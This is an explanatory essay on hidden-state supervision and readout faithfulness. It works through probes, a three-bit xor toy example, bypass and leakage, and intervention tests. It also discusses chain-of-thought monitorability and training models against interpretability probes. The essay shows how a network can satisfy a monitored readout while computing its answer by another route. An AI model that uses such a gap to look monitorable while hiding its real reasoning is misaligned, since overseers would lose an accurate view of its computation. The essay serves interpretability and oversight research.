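# Does Training Hidden States to Satisfy a Readout Make the Readout Faithful?

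## What it means to supervise a hidden state

Hidden-state supervision trains a neural network so that people who run it can read a chosen quantity from its internal states. A network turns an input into an answer through long lists of unlabelled numbers. A developer can attach a decoder to a chosen point inside the network and train the network until the decoder gives the right value of some quantity there, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the running total of a sum. Even a correct reading may not show how the network reaches its answer, because the training checks the reading and the answer separately.

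### Hidden states and probes

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each position a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per position. Some parts of each layer move information between positions, and others transform the vector at each position on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at a given layer as a running sum of the vector that entered at the bottom and everything the layers have added since. A hidden state is this vector at one layer and one position, for one input. The network converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, but hidden states at earlier layers have no fixed meaning for a reader.

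A readout is any decoder that turns a hidden state into a value a person can understand. A small, often linear, readout is called a probe, a name that comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Their probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and converts the result into probabilities over a set of labels. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b using examples with known labels, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. In their diagrams, they drew a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction, on each line from network to probe to show that the probe receives information from the network but sends no correction back.

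*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as two separate steps. A researcher first trains a network on its task. The researcher then freezes the network, collects its hidden states on a set of inputs, and fits a probe to predict a property from those states. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of readout can recover it from the hidden state.

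A readout's complexity affects what it shows about a hidden state. A linear probe finds only information that the state holds in a convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate why form matters with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. A large decoder can calculate a quantity that the network never calculated, so Barez and colleagues advise simple probes where possible. Even a simple probe does not show whether the network uses the information it finds, since a state can hold what they call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses.

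### When the readout's loss changes the network

Without the diode, which stops gradients from passing from the probe to the network, the probe's errors change the network's weights. Alain and Bengio briefly considered using this to train a network so that some layers would be *less* useful to a probe, and remarked that it would mean "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model".

Engineers were already using this kind of training signal to improve networks' performance. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) attached small classifiers to the middle layers of image-recognition networks and added their weighted losses to the main loss. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) lists "intermediate supervision" and "auxiliary supervision" as other names for this technique. The engineers could discard the added classifiers after training, whereas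 a developer who wants an explanation keeps them and reads their output.

The general training objective is the same in both uses:

total loss = task loss(answer, y) + λ × readout loss(r(h), z)

Here y is the correct answer, h is the hidden state, r is the readout, z is the correct value of the quantity that the readout should report, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the readout counts. Suppose a word problem says that a teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, and asks how many are left. The answer y is 31. The developer might require one hidden state to decode to the intermediate result, z = 36.

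The task loss rewards the answer 31 however the network reaches it, and the readout loss rewards a state from which r recovers 36, whatever the rest of the network does with that state. If the two losses conflict, raising λ makes the network give up more accuracy on the answer for accuracy in the readout. Neither loss rewards computing 31 *from* the 36 in that state.

The way training works makes the gap concrete. For each weight in the network, training calculates the gradient, that is, how a small change in the weight would alter the total loss, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. In a plain layered network the readout loss has a gradient only for the readout's own weights and for the weights that come before h, because later weights cannot affect h. The layers that turn the state into an answer learn from the task loss alone. (Networks that loop back through the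 same weights blur this separation, but there too the readout loss attaches to what the state decodes to and not to its later use.)

A hidden state that has gone through such training is a supervised state. A successful probe on it is weaker evidence than a successful probe on a frozen network. If a probe finds 36 in a supervised state, 36 is there because the developer penalised its absence, whereas a frozen network came to represent it without that penalty.

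### Three ways to apply the pressure

The most direct way to supervise a hidden state h is to send gradients through a decoder. The decoder predicts z from h, and the gradient of the prediction loss flows back through the decoder into h and the weights that produced it. The decoder may be a small probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a loss that pushes hidden states to the desired side of each probe's decision boundary, and refits the probes during training. The decoder may also be a language model that writes a whole sentence. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) use the term "generative reconstruction" for requiring an auxiliary decoder to recover the text of a reasoning step from the state assigned to that step.

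Training a hidden state through a decoder constrains only the parts of the state that affect the decoder's output. If a linear readout maps a state of d numbers to k numbers, with k smaller than d, there are at least d − k independent directions in which the state can change without affecting the output. The state can hold anything in those directions without changing the readout loss.

A developer can instead leave the decoder out of the loss and train the state h to match a target vector t, for instance by penalising the squared distance between them. Chen and colleagues call this geometric compression. The target usually comes from a network that has processed the written version of the step, which in their account is typically a frozen encoder. The penalty applies to every number in the state, so anything the state holds beyond t counts as error. Because the developer knows which step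 each target stands for, they can then interpret a state by finding the nearest target. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one looser version, which projects the hidden states and the written steps into a shared space of learned prototypes and aligns them there. This also handles solutions that have many more written tokens than hidden steps.

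The third option is to pay the readout's score as a reward. In reinforcement learning a network produces an output, some rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A readout can supply part of the score, so that training maximises the average of

task reward + λ × readout score

over outputs that the network itself generates. No gradient passes through the readout here. The training signal contains no information about which change to h would raise the score, only that some outputs came with higher scores than others. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) draws a closely related line, between preference-based training on a probe and regularisation by gradients through one.

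Some people think nobody should ever train on signals from interpretability tools. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* calls this the categorical view, attributes it to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and argues against it. The worry behind the view is that a network trained to satisfy a readout may learn to do so while the thing the readout was supposed to measure continues unchanged.

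### Why latent reasoning makes the question pressing

Until recently, the people who monitor language models could read the chain of thought, the working that models write out to solve hard problems, which is easier to read than hidden states. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. These notes are an incomplete record, but OpenAI has said that reading them helped it catch misbehaviour in a model during training.

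In ordinary text generation, the network computes a hidden state, converts it into probabilities over words, picks a word, and feeds that word back in. In latent reasoning, as Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, the network instead uses the hidden state itself, or a simple transformation of it, as its next input. It repeats this for a number of steps before returning to text to give its answer, so the reader sees only the final answer. The method is attractive because picking a word discards information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives the example of a state that represents several plausible next steps at once. Committing to a word eliminates all but one of them, but latent reasoning can preserve them.

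The question took on practical importance in September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything down. This is a much smaller step than dropping the text altogether. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. It also mentions that one could monitor activations, the numbers inside the network.

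If a model no longer writes out its reasoning, one remedy is to train its hidden steps to be readable. Latent process supervision means training the intermediate hidden states on known reasoning steps, as well as on the final answer. The objective has the form already given, with one readout loss for each step. In the pencil problem, one latent step might have to decode to "3 × 12 = 36" and the next to "36 − 5 = 31".

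Readability is often not the main reason for supervising hidden states. Chen and colleagues favour process supervision because a loss on the answer alone gives the later latent steps too weak a signal to learn from, and Li and colleagues present theirs as a way to stop latent states from collapsing into one another. Even when the supervised states decode into steps, those steps may not be the reasoning the model used. Chen and colleagues note that latent states have no observable ground truth. Nobody knows what the correct hidden state for "36" would look like, so the labels come from solutions written out in words, and a match shows only that the state agrees with a written solution. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a latent thought that explains anything should decode into the reasoning that the answer follows. Recovering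 a complete chain of steps does not by itself show that the answer follows it.

### Two senses of a faithful readout

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind a model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. As an example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness, they describe a component that learns to generate explanations from human-written ones. A readout trained on written reasoning steps is worryingly similar. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable.

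For a supervised state, "reflects the process" can mean two different things.

In the component sense, a readout is faithful if the network computes its answer from the state being read. If the state reads 36 and the network's next step is to subtract 5, the network must subtract it from that 36. Changing the state during the run so that it reads 40 should then change the answer from 31 to 35. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of this kind. It requires the variable to be part of the computation that produces the output, and the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the variable. The alterations must also stay within the range for which training prepared the network, since otherwise the result reflects how the network behaves on states that did not occur in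 training.

In the gauge sense, a readout is faithful if it tracks the computation that produces the answer without being part of it. Pushing a fuel gauge's needle to "full" doesn't make the car go further, but the gauge is still good because the fuel level moves the needle. Similarly, suppose a network's early layers compute 36 and pass it along two paths, one into the supervised state and one straight to the layers that produce the answer. Changing the state to 40 leaves the answer at 31. But if the early layers make an error and produce 38, the readout shows 38 and the answer becomes 33.

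In this arrangement, called a shared source, the readout and the answer depend on the same earlier computation, but the answer does not use the supervised state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give it as a reason for caution, since an earlier layer that drives both a state and a behaviour would explain why the state predicts the behaviour. Editing the supervised state would not correct the network's answer, but the readout may still be good enough to warn of problems, provided that the two paths continue to carry the same information on the inputs that matter.

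Reliance is the degree to which the network's answer changes when someone changes the supervised state. Joshi and colleagues insist on distinguishing reliance from decodability, which is only a correlation. Measuring reliance requires intervening, which means deliberately altering the state during a run and observing what happens downstream.

Content is the information the supervised state carries about the current problem. Reliance does not guarantee content, because later layers may need a roughly typical vector in that place to work, even if the vector is the same for every problem and so carries nothing about pencils.

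A bypass is a route to the answer that does not pass through the supervised state. When the answer and the supervised state share a source, there is a bypass, but the readout can still work as a gauge. With other bypasses it cannot. For example, the network might recognise a familiar type of question and produce 31 from a memorised pattern, while a separate set of weights computes 36 for the readout.

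In leakage, by contrast, the network does use the supervised state, but the state also contains information that the readout does not show, and the network uses that too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The label correctly names part of what the variable encodes, and changing the variable has the predicted effect on the output, but a person reading the label cannot tell that gender played a part. In the pencil problem, a state that decodes to 36 could also contain the final answer, 31, in a direction that the readout does not detect.

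## Why a correct readout does not settle how the answer is computed

A three-bit example shows how a network can satisfy a readout but compute its answer another way. The input bits a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network must output a xor b xor c, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The developer also trains one unit inside the network to show the intermediate result s = a xor b. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the readout should show 1 and the answer should be 0.

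### Four networks with perfect scores

At least four different networks give the right answer and the right readout on all eight possible inputs.

Network A works as the developer intended. It computes s, stores it in the supervised unit, and combines that unit's value with c to get the answer.

Network B computes b xor c and combines the result with a. It also computes s and stores it in the supervised unit, but nothing later in the network reads that unit, which makes this a bypass.

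Network C stores s + 0.1c in the supervised unit and computes the answer from that unit alone. The unit can hold 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, for which the correct answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The readout reports 1 whenever the unit is above 0.5, so it always shows s correctly but never shows the trace of c that has leaked into the unit.

Network D computes s once and copies it into two units. The readout uses the first copy, and the network computes the answer from the second copy and c, so both depend on the same computation of s.

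Interventions can reveal differences between these networks that their scores do not show. The first intervention in the table replaces the supervised unit's value with its value from a run on another input, drawn at random from the same eight. The second overwrites the unit with the clean 0 or 1 that the readout shows. The third flips s where the network first computes it, before any copying or mixing.

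| Network | Accuracy after swapping in a value from a random input | Accuracy after writing in the clean value of s | What changes when s flips upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intended) | 50% | 100% | Readout and answer |
| B (bypass) | 100% | 100% | Readout only |
| C (leakage) | 50% | 50% | Readout and answer |
| D (shared source) | 100% | 100% | Readout and answer |

In A, the swapped-in s matches the original half the time, and the answer is right exactly when it matches. C also drops to 50%, but for a different reason. Its supervised unit determines the whole answer, so the network outputs the other input's answer, which is correct for the original input half the time. Writing in the clean value separates the two. In A the unit already holds that value and nothing changes. In C the clean value erases the trace of c, and the network answers as if c were 0, which is right for half the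 inputs. (Writing in a 0 or a 1 at random also gives 50% in C.)

Flipping s where it is computed distinguishes B from D. In D, an error in s changes both the readout and the answer, so a wrong readout signals a wrong answer. In B, the readout can be wrong while the answer is right, and an error in computing b xor c would make the answer wrong without changing the readout. Flipping the input bit a would not distinguish the two, because it would change the readout and the answer in all four networks.

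### Why no weight on the readout selects network A

All four networks have a task loss of zero. If the readout loss is the share of wrong readings, their readout loss is zero too. The total loss for each is then 0 + λ × 0 = 0, the lowest possible value, for any λ. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 therefore doesn't change their total losses, though it might change which network training finds first.

A stricter readout loss can break the tie with C. Suppose the developer penalises the squared distance between the supervised unit and s. C's penalty is then 0.01 on the half of inputs where c = 1, or 0.005 on average, and a larger λ gives it more weight. But if C stores s + 0.01c instead, the average penalty falls to 0.00005, and the later layers can still recover c if they are sensitive enough. B and D have no penalty because their supervised units hold exactly s.

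The two losses are separable in the sense that a network can satisfy each with different weights.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, a hand-built network that adds three integers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output depends only on the second. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit's output weight is zero. This proves that a probe can be perfectly accurate on a unit with no causal role in the output, though a hand-built network can't show how often training produces such units.

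*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the positions that covered the objects, but replacing the states at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the states flipped predictions even though probes found little information about the count there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to a similar gap in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

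These cases concern probes in general, but Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained a hidden state with a readout loss in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught Llama 3 8B, a language model, invented facts such as who a character's spouse is and where the spouse was born. They then asked it where the character's spouse was born, without letting it write out any steps. The readout loss pushed one hidden state, a third of the way up the network, to encode the spouse's name. The loss reached zero on the training questions, but accuracy on new questions stayed at chance.

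This is not a clear case of a bypass, because the readout was also close to chance on new questions. The model had learned to produce the right names for the training questions without learning a general first step, which shows that a readout loss of zero in training need not carry over to new inputs. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their objective did not train the model to use the name for the second lookup. They suggest that a richer objective could require the state to affect later layers, which is close to training on interventions.

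### When the answer stage can see the question

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, give a formal version of the argument for latent reasoning. They divide the model into two parts. A generator G takes the question x and produces a sequence of hidden states z = G(x). An answer model p then receives both x and z and assigns probabilities to possible answers. Training minimises the average, over questions x with worked solutions w and answers y, of

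−log p(y | x, z) + λ × representation loss(z, w)

The first term is the task loss. The second measures how badly the hidden states match or decode into the worked solution.

Some answer models give the same output whatever the content of z, so that p(· | x, z) = p(· | x, z′) for every question x and any two sequences z and z′ that G can produce. A model that answers from the question alone is one example. The representation loss depends on G and not on p, so training can make the hidden states decode perfectly while p remains insensitive to their content. Wei and colleagues conclude that supervised hidden states can coexist with an answer that is insensitive to their content. They also found both in trained systems, including one that needed something in the hidden-state slots but worked almost as well with another problem's states.

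A model whose answer does not depend on the hidden states z can minimise the objective if p is powerful enough. G computes z from x, so z contains no information that x lacks. Such a p could work out from x alone any answer it could give with the help of z. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same whether or not the answer depends on z.

This argument depends on p being "powerful enough". If p needs the latent steps because it can't do all the computation in one pass, ignoring z reduces accuracy. The argument is therefore strongest for questions the model could have answered without those steps. It also covers only part of the problem. Networks B and D have counterparts in the family because changing the supervised state doesn't change their answers, but C has none because its answer depends entirely on that state.

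Wei and colleagues address this by training the hidden states through a second answer model that cannot see the question. If that model's output did not depend on z, it would give the same answer to every question, so the loss can fall only if z contains useful information about the problem.

In the three-bit example, it matters which inputs the developer hides. If the answer stage sees none of a, b and c, a state holding only s is not enough, because s carries no information about c. Training would then force the state to carry c as well, as in network C. Hiding a and b but leaving c visible removes the routes that B and D use without forcing the state to carry c. Wei and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their states are meant to decode into a full worked solution, which should include everything the answer needs.

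### Does limited capacity force the network to use the state?

The losses do not distinguish between the four networks, so which one training produces depends on the architecture and on what gradient descent tends to find. A common hope is that a network with little spare capacity won't compute the same thing twice.

Counting operations gives this some support. Network A computes two xors and B computes three, so a tight limit on operations would favour A over B. The limit would do little to rule out D, which needs only an extra copy, or C, which uses a single unit for everything.

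A simpler bypass than B uses only the number of bits that are 1, t = a + b + c. The answer equals t − 2·max(0, t − 1) + 2·max(0, t − 2), which a network can compute in a single layer of standard units. A takes two layers because it has to compute s before combining it with c. A shortage of layers, rather than units, would therefore push a network toward this bypass.

Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, suggests how tight the limit must be. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) analyses linear models in which all tasks share one module. If the module's output has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, each task can have its own solution and nothing transfers between them. The paper concludes that limiting the shared module's capacity is necessary to force transfer. If this carried over directly,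 a readout and an answer with one output each would need only two dimensions to be computed independently, and the hidden states of language models have hundreds or thousands.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) treats the shared part of a network as a channel that can carry a limited number of bits. Correlated tasks can reuse the same bits, while weakly related tasks compete for space. However, an intermediate step can be essential to one way of solving a problem and still be uncorrelated with the solution. In the three-bit example, s and the answer cannot reuse the same bits, because knowing s does not help predict s xor c when c is random. A layer that holds s and c carries two bits, and so does a layer that holds s and the finished answer, so a limit on bits does not favor either layer.

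So the case from capacity rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. The 2020 paper confirmed on several kinds of network that the choice of capacity matters, but it measured how well the networks learned the tasks and did not check whether one task's answer passed through a state trained for another.

### Reusing what the network already computes

A better reason to expect A is that training may prefer to reuse a feature, meaning a quantity the network has already computed, over building a second one. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out how strong this preference is in two simple kinds of network, on the assumption that training finds the solution with the smallest weights. For two tasks trained together, the cost of a solution is

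2 × the sum over features of √(m² + n²)

where m and n are how strongly the auxiliary task and the main task use each feature. Suppose each task needs a feature at strength 1. If they use the same feature, the cost is 2 × √2, or about 2.83. If each has its own, the cost is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

This counts against network D, whose two copies of s could be merged. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If two units have close enough input weights, removing one and sharing the other strictly lowers the penalised loss. The theorem applies when both outputs read from the same layer. In a deep network, the readout might use one layer while the answer uses a copy at another position, and it isn't clear that weight decay would merge the two copies. The theorem also provides little evidence against B, because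 B's answer uses different features from the readout.

Lippl and Lindsey's experiments with small networks supported the theory. When two tasks shared all their features, learning them together gave better results on new data than learning the main task alone. In larger networks, joint training helped a convolutional network classify images but gave a vision transformer no similar benefit.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found evidence that their networks learned addition twice when one adder would have been enough. They trained the networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. They then identified the weights needed for the first sum and removed them. A feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes inputs in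 sequence, got it right every time.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on the location of inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the tasks. They suggest that routing different numbers to one adder is hard to learn because the same weights must both move and transform the data. A supervised state is a somewhat easier case for reuse, since the readout and the answer start from the same inputs. Still, I would not rely on a network to reuse a computation just because reuse would be efficient.

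The best counterevidence comes from robots. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which control a robot by predicting both its movements and what its camera will see. When given a new instruction, these models often ignore it and reach for the object they usually reached for in training. Ji and colleagues added a loss that trained linear readouts to identify the instructed object from hidden states, then discarded the readouts before testing. On a benchmark of changed instructions, one model's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

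This result is more informative because the extra training examples did not demonstrate the right movement. They only paired a camera image with alternative instructions and marked the right object, so the robot's behaviour improved through a loss that applied only to what could be read inside the model.

Ji and colleagues explain this as a competition between two signals, one for the habitual object and one for the instructed object. In the original model, the instruction signal already influenced the robot's movements, but the habitual signal usually outweighed it. They tested this by amplifying the instruction signal during a run, without further training, which raised success from 3.8% to 53.0% on a subset of tasks. After training with the readout loss, the instruction signal was stronger and pointed in roughly the same direction as before. Strengthening a signal the model already used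 was apparently the easiest way to satisfy the readout.

That is good evidence that a readout loss can change the computation behind a network's behaviour, but this may not hold for quantities the network did not already represent and use. If s is new to the network, there is no existing connection from s to the answer for the readout loss to strengthen.

### When the direct route is hard to learn

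Network B is easy to learn with three bits, but it would be much harder with a hundred. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves this for parity, the task of computing the xor of a hidden subset of d input bits. The number of training updates needed grows polynomially with d when the intermediate results are supervised, but without that supervision a network stays close to chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the negative result to training on a finite set of examples. The difficulty is specific to learning from averaged gradients, since an ordinary algebraic method can solve parity quickly.

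This gives a reason to expect the supervised steps to matter on hard problems. If gradient descent cannot find a direct route from input to answer, and the trained network still answers correctly, the steps probably helped produce the answer. But the theorems don't rule out leakage or a second copy of each step, so they are stronger evidence against B than against C or D. Many problems used to test latent reasoning may also have direct routes that are easy enough to learn. Cui and colleagues found widespread shortcuts across latent reasoning methods. Stronger supervision reduced the shortcuts, but it also made the hidden states less able to keep several possibilities open.

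### Putting the state on the only path

A developer can remove the other routes to the answer instead of relying on training to favor the intended one. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They first tested existing models by replacing their latent states with states from a blank image, states from an example with a different answer, or random noise. Accuracy barely changed for several models, and for one it changed by at most half a percentage point. The answer stage could still access the image through other routes.

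In their own design, a state repeatedly takes in information from the image, and the model then discards everything else that depends on the image before it answers. Information from the image can therefore reach the answer only through that state. The model scored 81.2% on V*, a set of questions about high-resolution images, compared with 79.6% for the model it was built on, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. Five earlier latent reasoning models scored between 77.5% and 82.7% without this restriction but below 39% with it, even after retraining.

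Putting the state on the only path to the answer is the most dependable way to make the answer rely on it, because the reliance follows from the wiring. In the three-bit example, this means letting only the supervised unit and c reach the answer stage, which excludes networks B and D. The readout can still be incomplete, because a state on the only path can carry whatever helps the answer. Park and colleagues did not train their state to match any readout. In the terms used for concept bottleneck models, the state must be sufficient for the answer, but nothing makes it minimal, so network C remains possible.

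## How to test whether a readout matches the computation

In most networks, the input can affect the answer by several routes, so a developer has to test whether the answer depends on the supervised state. The tests range from checking the readout's accuracy more closely to editing the network while it runs. The weaker tests are easy to run, and if a readout fails one, there is little need for the others.

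### Readout accuracy against a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to check whether a probe finds the answer in the hidden state or learns the task itself. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

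On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer correctly predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

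A control helps only if it rules out the shortcut a probe could be using. For reasoning steps, that shortcut may be a state's position in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a reasoning chain would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

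Sometimes the most useful control is a classifier that doesn't use the hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's final answer was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only eleven features of the written text reached 0.77 to 0.78. The team also trained two probes in different ways on the same hidden states and compared their scores for wrong answers where a single step had ruined the attempt and wrong answers where a fresh attempt would have succeeded. The probes ranked the two kinds in opposite orders, so a readout depends partly on how the probe was trained.

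Control tasks can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a random-label control, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot encode anything about random labels. A state that clearly identifies the word already contains most of the information the control task needs.

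If a readout of a supervised state performs well on new inputs against suitable controls, the state contains the value and the readout did not have to compute it. This is not evidence that the network uses the value.

### Removing what the readout decodes

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use this as a test in *Amnesic Probing*. They fit a linear probe for the property, project the directions it uses out of the hidden states, and fit a new probe to what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered states.

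One test used the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. With the target word left in the input, BERT normally got about 94% of words right.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
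| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is a control, because removing a large part of any hidden state can do damage. A probe can find where phrases start from BERT's last layer, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties, but it returned only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, where they had removed 738 directions.

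Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed why removing a concept often removes other information too. If gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender will tend to use profession features as well, and projecting out the probe's directions damages both sets of features. They proved that this can happen even when the gender features alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, because the extra features widen the gap between the two classes.

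They then ran the removal on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. On synthetic text, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. Under amnesic probing, that fall would count as proof that the classifier used the concept. Stopping early did not help. In one case they stopped when accuracy first dropped, and by then changing the concept in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal. The removal had mixed the concept into features that the classifier did use.

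The same problem can arise with intermediate reasoning steps, because they usually correlate with the answer. In the pencil problem, larger products tend to go with larger answers, so removing the directions that encode the product may damage a separate copy of the answer.

### Deleting or swapping the whole state

A cruder test, which needs no probe, is to replace the supervised state with zeros, an average state or random noise and measure how much accuracy drops. A large drop shows that the network relies on having something suitable in that place, but not that it relies on the state's content. One system that Wei and colleagues tested hardly relied on the content.

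Swapping in the state from another input avoids this, because the replacement is a state the network produces. If accuracy drops, the network uses something in the state that differs between inputs.

Deleting a hidden state can make it seem unimportant even when replacing it with a state from another input has a large effect. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, called high-level and low-level, over 16 steps. When it solved mazes, zeroing the low-level state at any single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Swapping in the low-level state from another maze reduced it by 43 to 56 points. This is probably because the network can rebuild a zeroed state from the maze it is given, whereas a swapped-in state contains a coherent route for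 the wrong maze.

The direction of the error also helps show whether an edit did more than disrupt the network. On Sudoku, swapping in another puzzle's high-level state at the last step cut accuracy by 66.7 points and moved the output towards the other puzzle's clues. Disruption alone would not produce errors that fit the other puzzle.

A swap still can't show *which* content the network uses. In the three-bit example, the intended network and the leaky one both fell to 50%.

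### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter also predicts the result of the swap by writing down the algorithm that the readout implies and working out what it would output after the swap. The experimenter then checks whether the network outputs the same.

For the pencil problem, the implied algorithm multiplies 3 × 12 to get 36, then subtracts 5 to get 31. In a second problem, there are 4 boxes of 10 pencils and the teacher gives away 7, so the product is 40 and the answer is 33. If the network computes its answer from the product in the supervised state, replacing the first problem's state with the second's should give 40 − 5 = 35. An answer of 31 means the swap had no effect, and 33 suggests the state also carried the second problem's final answer. The network is unlikely to produce 35 by accident, because it is the answer to neither problem.

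Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the network's hidden states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives formal versions of this definition. Experimenters usually test only values that arise from real inputs, so a score of 100% supports the claim of causal abstraction for those swaps, not for every possible edit to the hidden states.

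The score needs a baseline. In the three-bit example, half of all random swaps leave a xor b unchanged, so the algorithm predicts no change in the answer. A network that ignores the supervised unit therefore scores 50%. An experimenter can avoid this by using only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a new answer.

### Changing something upstream

An interchange intervention on the supervised state cannot detect a source shared by the readout and the answer. To find one, the experimenter has to change something before the state and see whether the readout and the answer change together.

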